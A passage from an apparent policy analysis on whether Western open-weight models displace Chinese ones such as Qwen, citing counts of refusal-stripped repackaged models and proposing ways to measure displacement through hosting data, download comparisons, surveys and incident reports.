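A developer might also hope to get people who build on open models to use its own. If a Western model replaced Qwen as the usual starting point, many companies would get it inside other products without choosing it themselves. Its refusals might not survive the builders' changes, but any benefit from the developer's care with the training data would. This is a slow way to displace Chinese models, because people who have built tools around Qwen have a reason to start from the next Qwen.

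Chinese models also influence Western ones. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia, describes Western laboratories using Chinese models as teachers and as sources of synthetic training data, and gives Thinking Machines' Inkling as an example. A customer who replaces Qwen with Inkling has displaced a Chinese model by the definition used here, but is still using a model trained with help from Chinese ones.

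If developers moved to a popular Western base model, uncensored versions of it would probably follow. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts repositories on Hugging Face that hold or repackage models with their refusals removed. The share of new repositories built on Chinese models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed between 43% and 51%. Qwen accounts for 80% of the Chinese total, apparently because so many people use it. Whether a shift to uncensored Western models mattered would again depend on how capable the base model was.

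### What would measure displacement

The best data would come from hosting companies. OpenRouter, Amazon and their competitors can see which accounts used a Chinese model in the month before a Western release and which models the same accounts used three months later. They can also see which accounts had never used an open model before. If they published the totals without naming customers, the data would give a rough estimate of *s* and *n* for hosted use.

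Even so, some of those accounts would have changed models anyway. Researchers could allow for this by comparing download growth across model sizes, since a release mainly competes with models that run on similar hardware. Suppose, with invented figures, that downloads of Chinese models with 100 to 250 billion parameters grew by 5% in the three months after gpt-oss-120b came out, and downloads of Chinese models of other sizes grew by 25%. If the two groups had been growing at the same rate before the release, the 20-point difference would be a fair estimate of displacement. Lambert and Brand collect daily download counts for every model they track, so they may already have the data for this comparison.

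Private hosting needs a different method because outsiders can't see it. An auditor or government agency could ask a random sample of companies which models they run, which they ran a year ago and which they would have chosen if the Western model hadn't existed. People are poor at answering hypothetical questions like the last one, but the first two answers would be more reliable, especially if the companies kept the list of AI components that the House committees propose.

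The formula also needs real harm rates. CAISI and Gray Swan measured how often attacks succeed in tests, but a company that is never attacked suffers no harm, whichever model it uses. Incident reports that named the base model and its version would help, if someone also counted the companies that used that model without trouble. For attackers, it would help to know which open models investigators find after real crimes, and whether criminals switch to a new Western release within weeks of its publication or keep using the Chinese model they have.
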